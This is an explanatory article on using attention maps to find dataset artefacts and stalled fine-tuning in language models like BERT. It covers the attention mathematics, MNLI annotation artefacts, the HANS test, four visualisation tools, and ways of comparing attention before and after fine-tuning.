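# Using attention visualisation to find dataset artefacts and learning failures in fine-tuned language models

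## What is an attention map, and what can go wrong in fine-tuning?

A language model is a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts the model to one task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The fine-tuned model can score well by relying on accidental clues to the answer in the training examples, or it can fail to learn the task at all. Attention visualisation is one way to look for both problems. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks in which each word's representation draws on the representations of other words, in proportions that the network computes anew for every input. These proportions are the attention weights. They are numbers between 0 and 1, and anyone with access to the model's internals can print them and look for words with suspiciously large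 weights. Most direct studies of the method date from 2019 to 2023 and examined small classifiers, usually BERT, which Google released in 2018.

### From text to attention map

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and added some special ones. [CLS] opens every input, and [SEP] separates one sentence from the next. The pair "the judge slept" and "the judge rested" becomes nine tokens: [CLS] the judge slept [SEP] the judge rested [SEP].

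Every token begins as a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT) and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer first moves information between tokens by attention, then processes every token separately in a feed-forward network. Several attention heads move this information in parallel, each with its own learned weights. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads and the larger has 24 layers of 16, so anyone who shows a single attention map for an input has chosen it from 144 in the smaller model or 384 in the larger.

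The computation inside a head comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into tables, one row per token. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens, which is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The score is high when the two vectors point the same way.

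Dividing by √d, where d is the number of components in a query or key, keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head. If the components of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the attention weights in each row are positive and sum to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the value vectors for each row.

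Suppose a token's scaled scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for this token is 0.67 times the first value vector plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third. These weights form one row of an attention map, which is the table of all such rows for one head and one input. The map for the nine-token example has nine rows and nine columns, and people usually draw it as a heatmap or as lines of varying thickness between words.

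Attention entropy measures how spread out a row is. For weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ it is

$$H=-\sum_{j} a_j \ln a_j$$

The entropy of the row above is 0.27 + 0.34 + 0.22, or about 0.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum for three tokens is ln 3, or about 1.10, when all the weights are equal. The entropy is zero when one token has all the weight. Because the maximum for n tokens is ln n, longer inputs allow higher entropies, and comparisons between inputs of different lengths have to correct for this.

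The same example shows why the scores are scaled. With d = 64, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 come from raw dot products of 16, 8 and 0. A softmax of the raw numbers would give the first token 0.9997 of the weight, and the entropy would drop to about 0.003. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax's gradients in this region are small enough to hurt learning. Entropy collapse, a fall in attention entropy towards zero during training, often accompanies instability.

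Attention maps look different in models that generate text from left to right, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero and leaves the half of the table above the diagonal empty. The first row therefore always has a weight of 1 on the first token and an entropy of zero. BERT has no such mask, so each token can attend to every other token.

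An attention map leaves out the value vectors, so a token can receive a large weight even if its value vector contributes little. The map also doesn't show that each layer adds a token's old representation back to the new one. Whether a word that receives attention affects the prediction is therefore a separate and disputed question.

### How fine-tuning changes the model

BERT was first trained to predict hidden tokens and whether one passage followed another. To turn it into a classifier, Devlin and colleagues multiplied the last layer's vector at [CLS] by a new matrix with one row per label, then applied a softmax to get a probability for each label. For three labels, the new matrix adds 2,304 numbers to the 110 million in the smaller BERT, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them together. They note that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning, so training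 has to bring whatever the label requires to that position. The [CLS] row of the last layer's attention map is therefore an obvious place to look, because it shows which tokens feed the vector that the classifier uses. But it shows only the last step, and by then every token's vector already contains information from other tokens.

A generative model needs no [CLS]. The training data are pairs of a context x and a target text y, and fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to each target token, given the context and the target tokens before it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the quantity to maximise as

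$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A classification task fits this form if the target is simply the name of the label.

Retraining every weight of a very large model takes a lot of computing resources, so Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adapters (LoRA), which need less. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀, adds a correction BA, and trains only B, which is tall and thin, and A, which is short and wide. A matrix of 12,288 by 12,288, the size in GPT-3, has 151 million entries; with a rank of 4, B and A together have about 98,000. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes exponential growth in the literature on the method.

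For anyone who inspects attention, LoRA has a convenient side and an awkward one. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins with exactly the attention maps of the original, and subtracting BA recovers them at any time. But Hu and colleagues got their smallest GPT-3 adapters by changing only the query and value matrices, and the value matrix does not enter the softmax. A change there leaves the weights of its own layer untouched and alters what those weights carry. Part of what fine-tuning does can thus escape the map of the layer where it happens. (Full fine-tuning changes the value matrices too, so the problem is not peculiar to LoRA.)

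### Dataset artefacts and shortcuts

Much of the work on accidental clues concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The standard training set is MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built from ten genres of English in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took each premise from an existing text and paid crowd workers to write three hypotheses for it: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The training part has 392,702 pairs. According to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), the corpus is balanced, with about a third of the pairs under each label.

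That base rate gives a way to define a dataset artefact. Let Y be the label and A some attribute of the input, such as the presence of a word. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, call A an artefact if

$$P(Y \mid A) \neq P(Y)$$

The inequality means that knowing A changes the odds of the label. On its own, this test is too broad because it also includes legitimate evidence. "Wonderful" predicts a favourable review, and it should, because favourable words are what the task measures; Ravuru and Srivastava make the same point about their own sentiment data. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that the correlation holds in the training data but would not hold in an ideal sample of the task. Nobody has that ideal sample, so calling something an artefact always involves a judgement about what the task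 is. A rating such as "8/10" in a film review is an artefact if the model is meant to infer sentiment from prose, but it is good evidence if the aim is only to sort reviews.

Negation words in MNLI are a clear example. Adding "not" is a quick way to write a sentence that is definitely false, and crowd workers did so. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate contradiction. For "never" in MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava give an odds ratio of 2.86, which raises the probability of contradiction from a third to about 59%. Gururangan and colleagues also trained a simple word-counting classifier that saw only the hypothesis. The task makes no sense without the premise, yet the classifier got about 53% of MNLI right, against 35% for always giving the most common label.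 The dataset has too many contradictions of one sort, though this doesn't make any single pair wrong.

Word overlap is less visible. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Of these, 2,158 were labelled entailment and 261 were not, so this overlap raises the probability of entailment from a third to 89%. The rule "if all the words match, answer entailment" gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

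Pezeshkpour and colleagues distinguish granular artefacts, which consist of particular tokens, from abstract ones, which are patterns across the input. Attention can fall on a granular artefact such as the negation word "never", but an abstract one such as overlap between two sentences has no single token for attention to fall on.

An artefact is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only if a model uses it to make predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava used statistical tests to select ten regularities in MNLI, had a language model edit each one out of example pairs without changing the correct label, and measured how much the predictions changed. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the ten, and those of RoBERTa, which has the same design but more thorough pre-training, depended on six. Neither model used one regularity ("always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in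 the hypothesis), although it had an odds ratio of 10. The counts may be too high, because the edits removed co-occurring regularities together and so gave only an upper limit on the effect of each. Ravuru and Srivastava did not run this test on generative models.

The data may contain a regularity, the model may attend to it, and the prediction may depend on it. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

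### HANS, a test on which the overlap rule fails

To find out whether models follow the overlap rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. Every hypothesis in it consists of words from its premise. In half of the pairs the rule gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. HANS is an out-of-distribution test, meaning a test on data in which the regularities of the training set no longer hold. It covers the general rule and two narrower versions. BERT, after fine-tuning on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set and did as follows on HANS, where guessing would give 50%:

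| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is… | A pair on which the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

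The overall average is about 55%, close to chance, because the model answered "entailment" nearly every time. People were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair: crowd workers got 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the others right, and three linguists averaged 97%. McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT lacked the necessary grammar, since it does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, and they attribute the failure mostly to the training set. But the training set cannot fully explain it, because RoBERTa reached 74.5% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning on the same MNLI data in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments.

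### Three ways to fail

Training looks normal when a model learns a shortcut, but in a stalled run the model learns almost nothing and stays near chance. Devlin and colleagues got erratic results when fine-tuning the larger BERT on small datasets, so they restarted training several times with the data in a different order and newly initialised classifier weights, then kept the best run. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) describes a failed run on RTE, an NLI dataset with about 2,500 training pairs. The loss (the error that training tries to reduce) stayed practically constant. The gradients, which determine how much each weight changes, were large enough for learning only in the top layers and vanished in the bottom ones.

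Here, training is unstable when the loss jumps or diverges partway through a run. The BERT literature uses "instability" more loosely, to describe runs that differ only in their random seed but end with very different scores. In many of the low-scoring runs, training stalled.

The usual check is accuracy on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that the model did not see in training. This makes a stall obvious on MNLI, where a model that always gives the same answer scores about 36%, compared with 84% for a successful run. The check is weaker on imbalanced data. If nine in ten examples share a label, a model that always gives that label scores 90%. If an unstable run recovers, its final score may not reveal the instability, but the jump still appears in the loss curve.

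Testing on held-out data does not expose the shortcut, because those data contain the same artefact. Only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs contradict the overlap rule. A test set of 10,000 pairs with the same make-up would contain about seven such pairs, so a model that always followed the rule would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Testing on new genres does not help much either. MNLI has a second test set from genres absent from the training data, but crowd workers wrote its hypotheses under the same instructions. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier scored 52.3% on that set, almost as high as its 53.9% on the familiar genres.

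They also split the test pairs by whether that classifier got them right. On the familiar genres, one of the best NLI models before BERT scored 77% overall, 87.6% on the pairs the classifier got right and 64.1% on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues interpreted the gap as heavy reliance on artefacts. Some of the gap may only reflect that pairs without an obvious clue are harder for any reader, so a purpose-built test set like HANS is stronger evidence. But HANS catches the overlap rule because McCoy and colleagues already suspected it and wrote sentences to test for it. No such test set exists for an artefact that nobody suspects, so researchers first need another way to notice it.

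## What can a person see in a fine-tuned model's attention maps?

Someone reading attention maps doesn't need to guess beforehand which artefact to look for, because a word that should not matter may stand out. For *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) interviewed machine-learning researchers about such plots, and one researcher hoped to notice when a model is "looking at the wrong thing, even if the result is correct". But there are a great many maps, most of them look alike, and anyone who goes through enough of them will find one that seems to mean something.

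### Four ways to draw attention

The simplest visualisation shows the input in two columns, with lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, a free tool that does this. A thicker line means a larger weight, and each head has its own colour. For sentence pairs, a filter keeps only the lines from one sentence to the other. A second view shows thumbnails of all the heads' maps, with one row per layer.

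The third view in BertViz shows how a single token's attention weights are computed. It displays the 64 components of the token's query, those of every key, and their component-by-component products. Vig used it on a head in GPT-2 (an early generative model from OpenAI) whose weights shrink with distance. The queries were nearly the same for almost every token, so the content of the text hardly mattered, and a handful of components produced most of the decline. If a head like that gives a suspicious word a large weight, the reason is probably just that the word is close by.

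With BertViz, the user has to connect one layer with the next. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a tool that makes these connections. It starts from [CLS] in the last layer, the position that feeds the classifier, and keeps every token to which [CLS] gives a weight above a threshold in at least one head. It then repeats this step for each of those tokens one layer earlier, and so on down to the first layer. The display is a set of rings, one per layer, with [CLS] in the centre. Colours show whether a link passes the threshold in the pre-trained model, the fine-tuned model or both.

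A row of up to five dots above each word summarises its links:

$$I_l(w)=\frac{1}{L-l+1}\sum_{l'=l}^{L}\alpha^{L-l'}\,c_{l'}(w)$$

Here $c_{l'}(w)$ counts the links from word w at layer l′ to the tokens already in the display, L is the number of layers and l is the earliest layer that the user includes. DeRose and colleagues set α to 0.5, so links count half as much with each layer further from the classifier. A word with two links in layer 12 and four in layer 11 gets (2 + 0.5 × 4) / 2, or two dots. The score ignores the links' weights, so a link just above the threshold adds as much as one with a weight of 0.9.

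With both tools, the user has to choose an input first. T3-Vis (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) instead starts with the whole dataset and draws one point per example. It places the points either by the model's internal representations or by how confident and consistent the model was on each example during training. Clicking a point opens its text and a grid of all the attention heads. For each head, the grid can show either its attention map, for that example or averaged over the dataset, or an estimate of how much the model's error would change without that head. The user can also remove a head and see how the prediction changes. Besides attention, T3-Vis offers two attribution methods, which score how much each input word contributed to the prediction.

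AttentionViz, the tool from Yeh and colleagues, drops the map altogether and plots the queries and keys of one head for 200 sentences at once, about 10,000 points. The aim is for a query to lie near the keys that it gives large weights. Raw queries and keys often form two separate clouds, so Yeh and colleagues first shift all the keys by the same vector v. This changes no attention weight, because for a query x and keys $y_1, \dots, y_n$

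$$\frac{e^{x\cdot(y_j+v)}}{\sum_k e^{x\cdot(y_k+v)}}=\frac{e^{x\cdot v}\,e^{x\cdot y_j}}{e^{x\cdot v}\sum_k e^{x\cdot y_k}}=\frac{e^{x\cdot y_j}}{\sum_k e^{x\cdot y_k}}$$

They also multiply the queries by a constant and divide the keys by it, which leaves every dot product unchanged. After this, closeness tracks the dot product well in BERT (a mean rank correlation of −0.94 between distance and dot product) and less well in GPT-2 (−0.79). Reducing 64 dimensions to two or three then adds more distortion. One of the interviewed researchers asked how to know whether to trust the plot, and Yeh and colleagues do not have a full answer. They looked only at pre-trained models, so how fine-tuning affects these plots is an open question.

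| Tool | Question it helps to answer | Models in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| BertViz | Which tokens does this head attend to in this input? | BERT, GPT-2 |
| Attention Flows | Through which words could information have reached the classifier, and what did fine-tuning change? | BERT |
| T3-Vis | Which examples deserve a closer look, and which heads matter? | Classifiers and a summariser built on BERT |
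| AttentionViz | What does this head do across many sentences? | BERT, GPT-2, an image model |

For a current open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), BertViz is the easiest place to start. According to BertViz's documentation, its first two views work with most models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to run open-weight models. These views also accept a user's own fine-tuned model. When a BertViz user asked about Llama models, another user replied that Mistral, a similar model, had worked. The component view still runs only on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although someone requested a Llama version on BertViz's *Issues* page in March 2024.

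The other three tools need more work. T3-Vis also builds on the Hugging Face library, but on a 2021 version. AttentionViz accepts new models, but preparing each text dataset took Yeh and colleagues about three hours on a data-centre GPU, even for models as small as BERT. Attention Flows draws 12 heads beside every token because the smaller BERT has 12 per layer, so a model with 32 heads per layer would need a new design.

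### Long inputs and fast attention code

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the format in which the library returns attention weights: for every layer and head, a table with as many rows and columns as the input has tokens. Models with seven or eight billion parameters commonly have 32 layers of 32 heads. At two bytes per weight, an input of 4,096 tokens produces

$$32\times 32\times 4096^2\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 34\ \text{GB}$$

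That is more than twice the memory that the model needs at the same precision. Doubling the length of the input quadruples the figure to 137 GB. The smaller BERT, with 144 heads and at most 512 tokens, needs about 75 MB. More memory would not solve the problem for a human reader, because a single 4,096 by 4,096 map has twice as many cells as a 4K screen has pixels, and there are 1,024 maps.

A user therefore has to choose which parts of the attention maps to view. BertViz can display only certain layers, which its documentation recommends for large models and long texts. When a generative model does classification, the last token before the answer serves the same purpose as [CLS], and its rows across all the heads take up only 8 MB. But these rows don't show how information reached the other tokens in earlier layers, which is what DeRose and colleagues wanted to trace.

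Most current software never holds the full table of attention weights. With the method in *FlashAttention* (2022), the chip works through each row of scores in blocks and keeps only the largest score so far, a running sum of the exponentials and a running weighted sum of the value vectors. For example, a row with scores of 2, 1 and 0 might be split into a block of two and a block of one. Relative to the largest score, the exponentials in the first block sum to 1 + 0.37 = 1.37, and the second block brings the sum to 1.50. This is the softmax's final divisor, but by the time the chip has it, the first two scores are gone. The head's output is the same as with ordinary attention (*Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025) calls the computation exact), but there is no row of weights left to print.

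According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the library by default uses an optimised routine called SDPA, which picks the fastest available method. In *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a post on the company's forum, a user of a speech model reports needing attention weights to get word timestamps, but neither the SDPA nor the FlashAttention code returned them.

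Users can get around this with a setting called "eager", which Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes as simple matrix multiplication without optimisation. All the options perform the same calculation, and users can switch between them without reloading the model. They can therefore fine-tune with the fast code and inspect the result with the slow code, but the memory problem returns in full during inspection.

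### Which patterns appear in BERT's maps

The most thorough attempt to catalogue attention maps by eye comes from Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Besides MNLI and RTE, these were SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question), MRPC and QQP (whether two sentences or questions mean the same) and STS-B (how similar two sentences are). Looking through the maps, they found five recurring patterns:

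- *Vertical*: almost every token attends to the same one or two tokens, which gives the map stripes.
- *Diagonal*: each token attends to the one before or after it.
- *Vertical and diagonal*: a mixture of the two.
- *Block*: tokens attend within their own sentence, so a sentence pair gives two squares.
- *Heterogeneous*: the map depends on the input and has no fixed shape.

Kovaleva and colleagues then labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier on them. The classifier reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.86 on the labelled maps. They mention no separate test set, so it may do worse on new maps. On up to 1,000 examples per task, it classed between 32% (MRPC) and 61% (QQP) of the maps as heterogeneous. Kovaleva and colleagues treat these shares as an upper limit on how many heads could capture meaningful structure, since a map without a fixed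 shape may not mean anything.

Kovaleva and colleagues found that the stripes fell almost entirely on [CLS] in the early layers and [SEP] in the later ones. They had also checked nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words, because a stripe on one of these could mean that the whole sentence attends to a telling word. [CLS] and [SEP] are attention sinks, meaning that they receive much attention whatever the input is. The [CLS] row of the last layer was no more informative. Its largest weights went to [SEP] for four of the seven tasks and to punctuation for the other three.

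AttentionViz lets the user hide such tokens and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. This makes the map easier to read but can mislead. If a sink receives 0.95 of the attention, a word with a weight of 0.02 appears as 0.40 once the sink is hidden.

Their result for negation suggests that this method can miss artefacts. Some heads attended more to negation words after fine-tuning on QNLI, though still very little compared with [CLS] and [SEP]. Kovaleva and colleagues do not report the same for MNLI, so these results would not have led anyone to suspect its problem with "never". The method may be too coarse. It adds up the attention a word gets from all the other tokens and divides by the length of the input, so in a pair of 30 tokens, a rise of 0.3 in the [CLS] row alone would change the result by only 0.01.

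Kovaleva and colleagues also compared each head's maps before and after fine-tuning. In every task except QQP, the maps in the last two layers changed most. They conclude that these layers encode task-specific information. That may be right, but the maps alone don't establish it. A late layer computes its queries and keys from the earlier layers' output, so small changes throughout the network can add up to a large change in the last layers' maps.

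### Disabling heads, and the two that match words

To find out which heads matter, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them one at a time. They replaced every weight in a head with 1/L, where L is the input length, so that each token attended equally to every token. Every task had heads whose removal raised the score, by between 0.1 percentage points (STS-B) and 1.2 (MRPC). On MRPC and RTE, even disabling a random head helped on average. Disabling the whole first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points, but on QNLI and MNLI disabling a layer could lower the score by up to 0.2 points.

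They read this as a sign that BERT has far more heads than it needs. But the individual gains deserve some scepticism. RTE's validation set has only 277 pairs, so the 3.2-point gain amounts to about nine pairs, and it comes from the layer that did best out of 12 on those same pairs.

The example most relevant to shortcuts involves two heads, one in the second layer and one in the fourth. Disabling them lowered the scores of both the STS-B and RTE models. Kovaleva and colleagues looked at the two heads' maps for some randomly chosen inputs and found high weights on words that appear in both sentences. They concluded that comparing the sentences word by word is probably a solid strategy for these two tasks. If the RTE model uses this strategy, it does something like the overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues tested with HANS.

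This is better evidence than a map alone because disabling the heads shows that the predictions depend on them, but it does not show that the model uses a shortcut. Setting all the weights to 1/L removes a head's entire attention pattern, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of word matching. For STS-B, shared words are also partly legitimate evidence, since similar sentences tend to share words. For RTE, Kovaleva and colleagues did not count how often word overlap coincides with entailment in the data.

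Fine-tuning probably did not create these heads either. They sit in early layers, whereas fine-tuning changed the last two layers most, and Yeh and colleagues found heads in pre-trained BERT whose tokens attend to other copies of the same word. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in a summariser, where "photo" gave nearly all its attention to other occurrences of "photo". Any model that compares two sentences needs some way to match their words, even if it also compares their grammar. One would need to run the RTE model on a test like HANS to tell whether it compares grammar or only matches words.

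Another pair of heads shows that a sensible-looking map can mislead. Kovaleva and colleagues took 473 sentences in which linguists had marked which words belong together in meaning, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Two of the 144 heads in pre-trained BERT tended to give these links high weights. Someone looking at the maps might conclude that these heads identify who did or felt what, yet disabling either one did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks. For the remaining five tasks, they could not find a similar interpretation of the heads that did matter.

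### Tracing attention back from the classifier

DeRose and colleagues applied Attention Flows to three of the same tasks, RTE, MRPC and QNLI, with accuracies of 68.6%, 86.5% and 91%. In one RTE pair, the premise is that Doha is the capital city of Qatar and the hypothesis is that Qatar is located in Doha. The fine-tuned model's links run through "capital city", the phrase that rules out the entailment, but the pre-trained model's do not. In MRPC pairs that are not paraphrases, the fine-tuned model attends to the words that differ between the sentences, while the pre-trained model's [CLS] attends mostly to phrases they share. The MRPC examples are some evidence against a word-matching shortcut, since a model that only looked for shared words would not need to attend to the differences.

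In many QNLI pairs where the sentence answers the question, question words connect to the answer, such as "what year" to "1950s". The task only requires a yes or a no, so the model does not strictly have to locate the answer. DeRose and colleagues infer from its attention to the answer that it is not merely picking up on irrelevant details.

A model can attend to the relevant words without understanding the question. Suppose a model has learned the rule "if the question asks for a year and the sentence contains one, answer yes". On a pair with "what year" and "1950s", it would attend to the same words as a model that understands the question. The two models would give different answers on a pair like "What year did the factory open?" and "The factory closed in 1974", where the rule gives the wrong answer. The QNLI pattern comes from pairs whose correct answer is yes, so it can't show which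 kind of model produced it. A model that attends to relevant words may also rely on irrelevant ones, which may appear in the same display or fall just below the threshold.

The display itself makes meaningful paths easy to find. Each ring can have up to five or ten more tokens than the one inside it, so after a few layers it may include most of a short sentence pair. The user then picks two words, and the tool highlights any paths that connect them. It would help to know whether such paths are rarer when the model gets the answer wrong, as it does on almost a third of the RTE pairs, but DeRose and colleagues do not make this comparison.

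Their tool shows one example at a time, and they acknowledge that the way users select examples is a limitation. They wanted a future version to search for similar patterns across a dataset, to check that a discovery holds for many examples.

If each head's largest weight in the [CLS] row fell on a random token of a 20-token input, about seven of BERT's 144 heads would have their largest weight on a suspected word by chance. In a model with 1,024 heads, about 51 would. Real heads are not random, and many favour sinks, but a person who is free to choose both the head and the example can illustrate almost any suspicion. A fairer procedure fixes the head and the word on one set of examples and then checks them on another.

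Three academic researchers in language processing and seven people recruited online, who said they had studied computer science as undergraduates, tried Attention Flows. The researchers liked the comparison by colour, although one found the central display rather complex. The online participants all reported that the fine-tuned model attended better to what mattered for the task. DeRose and colleagues asked for impressions of the tool and of the two models, but did not plant an artefact in the data to see whether anyone would find it. The feedback therefore doesn't settle whether people can find artefacts with the tool.

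### Did anyone find a fault in the data this way?

Li and colleagues found data problems with T3-Vis without reading attention maps. Researchers in their group examined a BERT-based model that sorts questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. In the scatterplot, misclassified examples far from any cluster of correctly classified ones were often mislabelled. The model also put a text about jobs available in Michigan under sport instead of business and finance. The text listed "hockey player", "football player" and "baseball player" among the job titles.

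Li and colleagues write that the model "attended to" these job titles, but their evidence came from a gradient-based attribution method, not from attention. The method estimates how much the score for a topic would change with each word. The group's attention maps came from a separate study of the summariser and showed patterns in the model's behaviour, such as the links between copies of "photo". Twenty researchers who watched a demonstration of T3-Vis praised its display of attention in long documents, but they were not looking for a known fault either.

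None of the papers behind the four tools links a fault in a generative model's training data to the model's attention maps. Vig comes closest, using the smallest version of GPT-2 (12 layers of 12 heads). He gave it the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question" and began the next one with either "She" or "He". In a head that seems to link pronouns to the people they refer to, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" attended more to "doctor". The model's continuations fitted these pairings. The two inputs differ only in the pronoun, so word order cannot explain the difference.

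Vig presents this as a possible source of gender bias, and that caution is appropriate because the evidence is a single pair of sentences. He used GPT-2 as OpenAI released it, without fine-tuning, and did not examine its training data. Attributing the bias to that data would require counting how often "she" refers to nurses and "he" to doctors in it. To show that the head matters, one would have to change its weights and see whether the continuation changes, and Vig left experiments of that kind for later.

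## How is attention compared before and after fine-tuning?

BERT's word-matching heads probably existed before fine-tuning, so we learn nothing about RTE by finding them in a model trained on it. The same problem arises with a suspicious attention weight. Suppose a classifier fine-tuned on MNLI gives "never" 0.3 of the attention in some [CLS] row. If the pre-trained model also gives it 0.3 on the same sentence, the pattern comes from pre-training, not MNLI. If the pre-trained model gives it 0.02, fine-tuning raised the weight, although not necessarily because of the artefact.

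The attention maps can be compared cell by cell, because both models have the same heads and split text into the same tokens. But a model may learn a shortcut without any change in attention. If a head already carried information about "never" to [CLS] before fine-tuning, the new classifier only has to learn that "never" goes with contradiction. The maps may therefore be unchanged whether the model learned a shortcut or learned nothing.

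### Cosine similarity and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Cosine similarity treats two maps, or two rows, as plain lists of numbers:

$$\cos(P,Q)=\frac{\sum_j p_j q_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}}$$

The similarity score is 1 for identical rows and 0 for rows that put their weight on entirely different tokens. *DeformAr* (2025) uses it to compare each head in an English and an Arabic model before and after the models were fine-tuned to recognise names in text. Many heads in layers 9 to 11 of the English model scored below 0.8, while fewer heads did in the Arabic model.

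Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the rows as probability distributions. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|R)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R),\qquad R=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Suppose a row is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) before fine-tuning and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) after. Their average, R, is (0.45, 0.2, 0.35). The old row's divergence from R is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.45) + 0 + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.35), or 0.184. The new row's divergence from R is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0 + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.35), or 0.161. Half their sum is about 0.17 nats, a quarter of the maximum of ln 2, or 0.69. The two rows' cosine similarity is 0.49.

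Many studies use the KL divergence directly. For these rows it is 0.70 in one direction and 0.82 in the other. It has no upper limit, so a single weight that drops almost to zero can dominate the result.

Attention sinks can hide a change from either measure. If a separator is added that receives 0.9 of the attention both before and after fine-tuning, and the other three tokens share the remaining 0.1 in the same proportions as in the earlier example, the rows become (0.9, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01) and (0.9, 0.02, 0.02, 0.06). The Jensen–Shannon divergence falls to 0.017 and the cosine similarity rises to 0.997, although the relative attention among the words has shifted just as much as it did without the separator. Neither measure shows which word gained attention. The results would be the same if the weight had moved from an informative word to a comma, so someone looking for artefacts has to inspect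 the rows directly.

### Which layers of BERT change, and how reliably

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the larger BERT's attention distributions before and after fine-tuning. They averaged it over all tokens, all 16 heads of a layer and all examples in each development set. On MNLI, SST-2 and MRPC, attention changed little in the lower and middle layers but changed drastically in the last layers. This agrees with what Kovaleva and colleagues found in the last two layers of the smaller BERT.

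An experiment by Hao and colleagues bears on whether the late layers merely pass on changes from lower layers. They restored the pre-trained parameters in one layer of the fine-tuned model at a time and measured how much the model's final representations changed. Restoring any one lower layer had little effect, while restoring a middle or late layer had more. So the lower layers probably contribute little, although ten changes that each have a small effect alone could still matter together. The experiment also measured representations rather than attention maps.

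They also fine-tuned two models on each dataset with different random seeds. On MNLI and SST-2, the two models had similar attention in the lower and middle layers but differed in the last ones. On MRPC, a smaller dataset, they already diverged around layer 9. The layers that change most during fine-tuning therefore also depend on the random seed. If a head in the last layer starts attending to "never", a run with another seed may not show the same change. A before-and-after difference should be compared with the difference between seeds, which two runs per dataset can estimate only roughly.

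To compare datasets, Hao and colleagues ran pairs of fine-tuned models on a mixture of 200 examples from each model's fine-tuning dataset. Attention was similar for every pair in roughly the first seven layers. In the last layers, it stayed relatively similar between the MNLI and RTE models, which do the same task. Attention in the MRPC and SST-2 models, which differ in both task and input format, diverged from the middle layers on.

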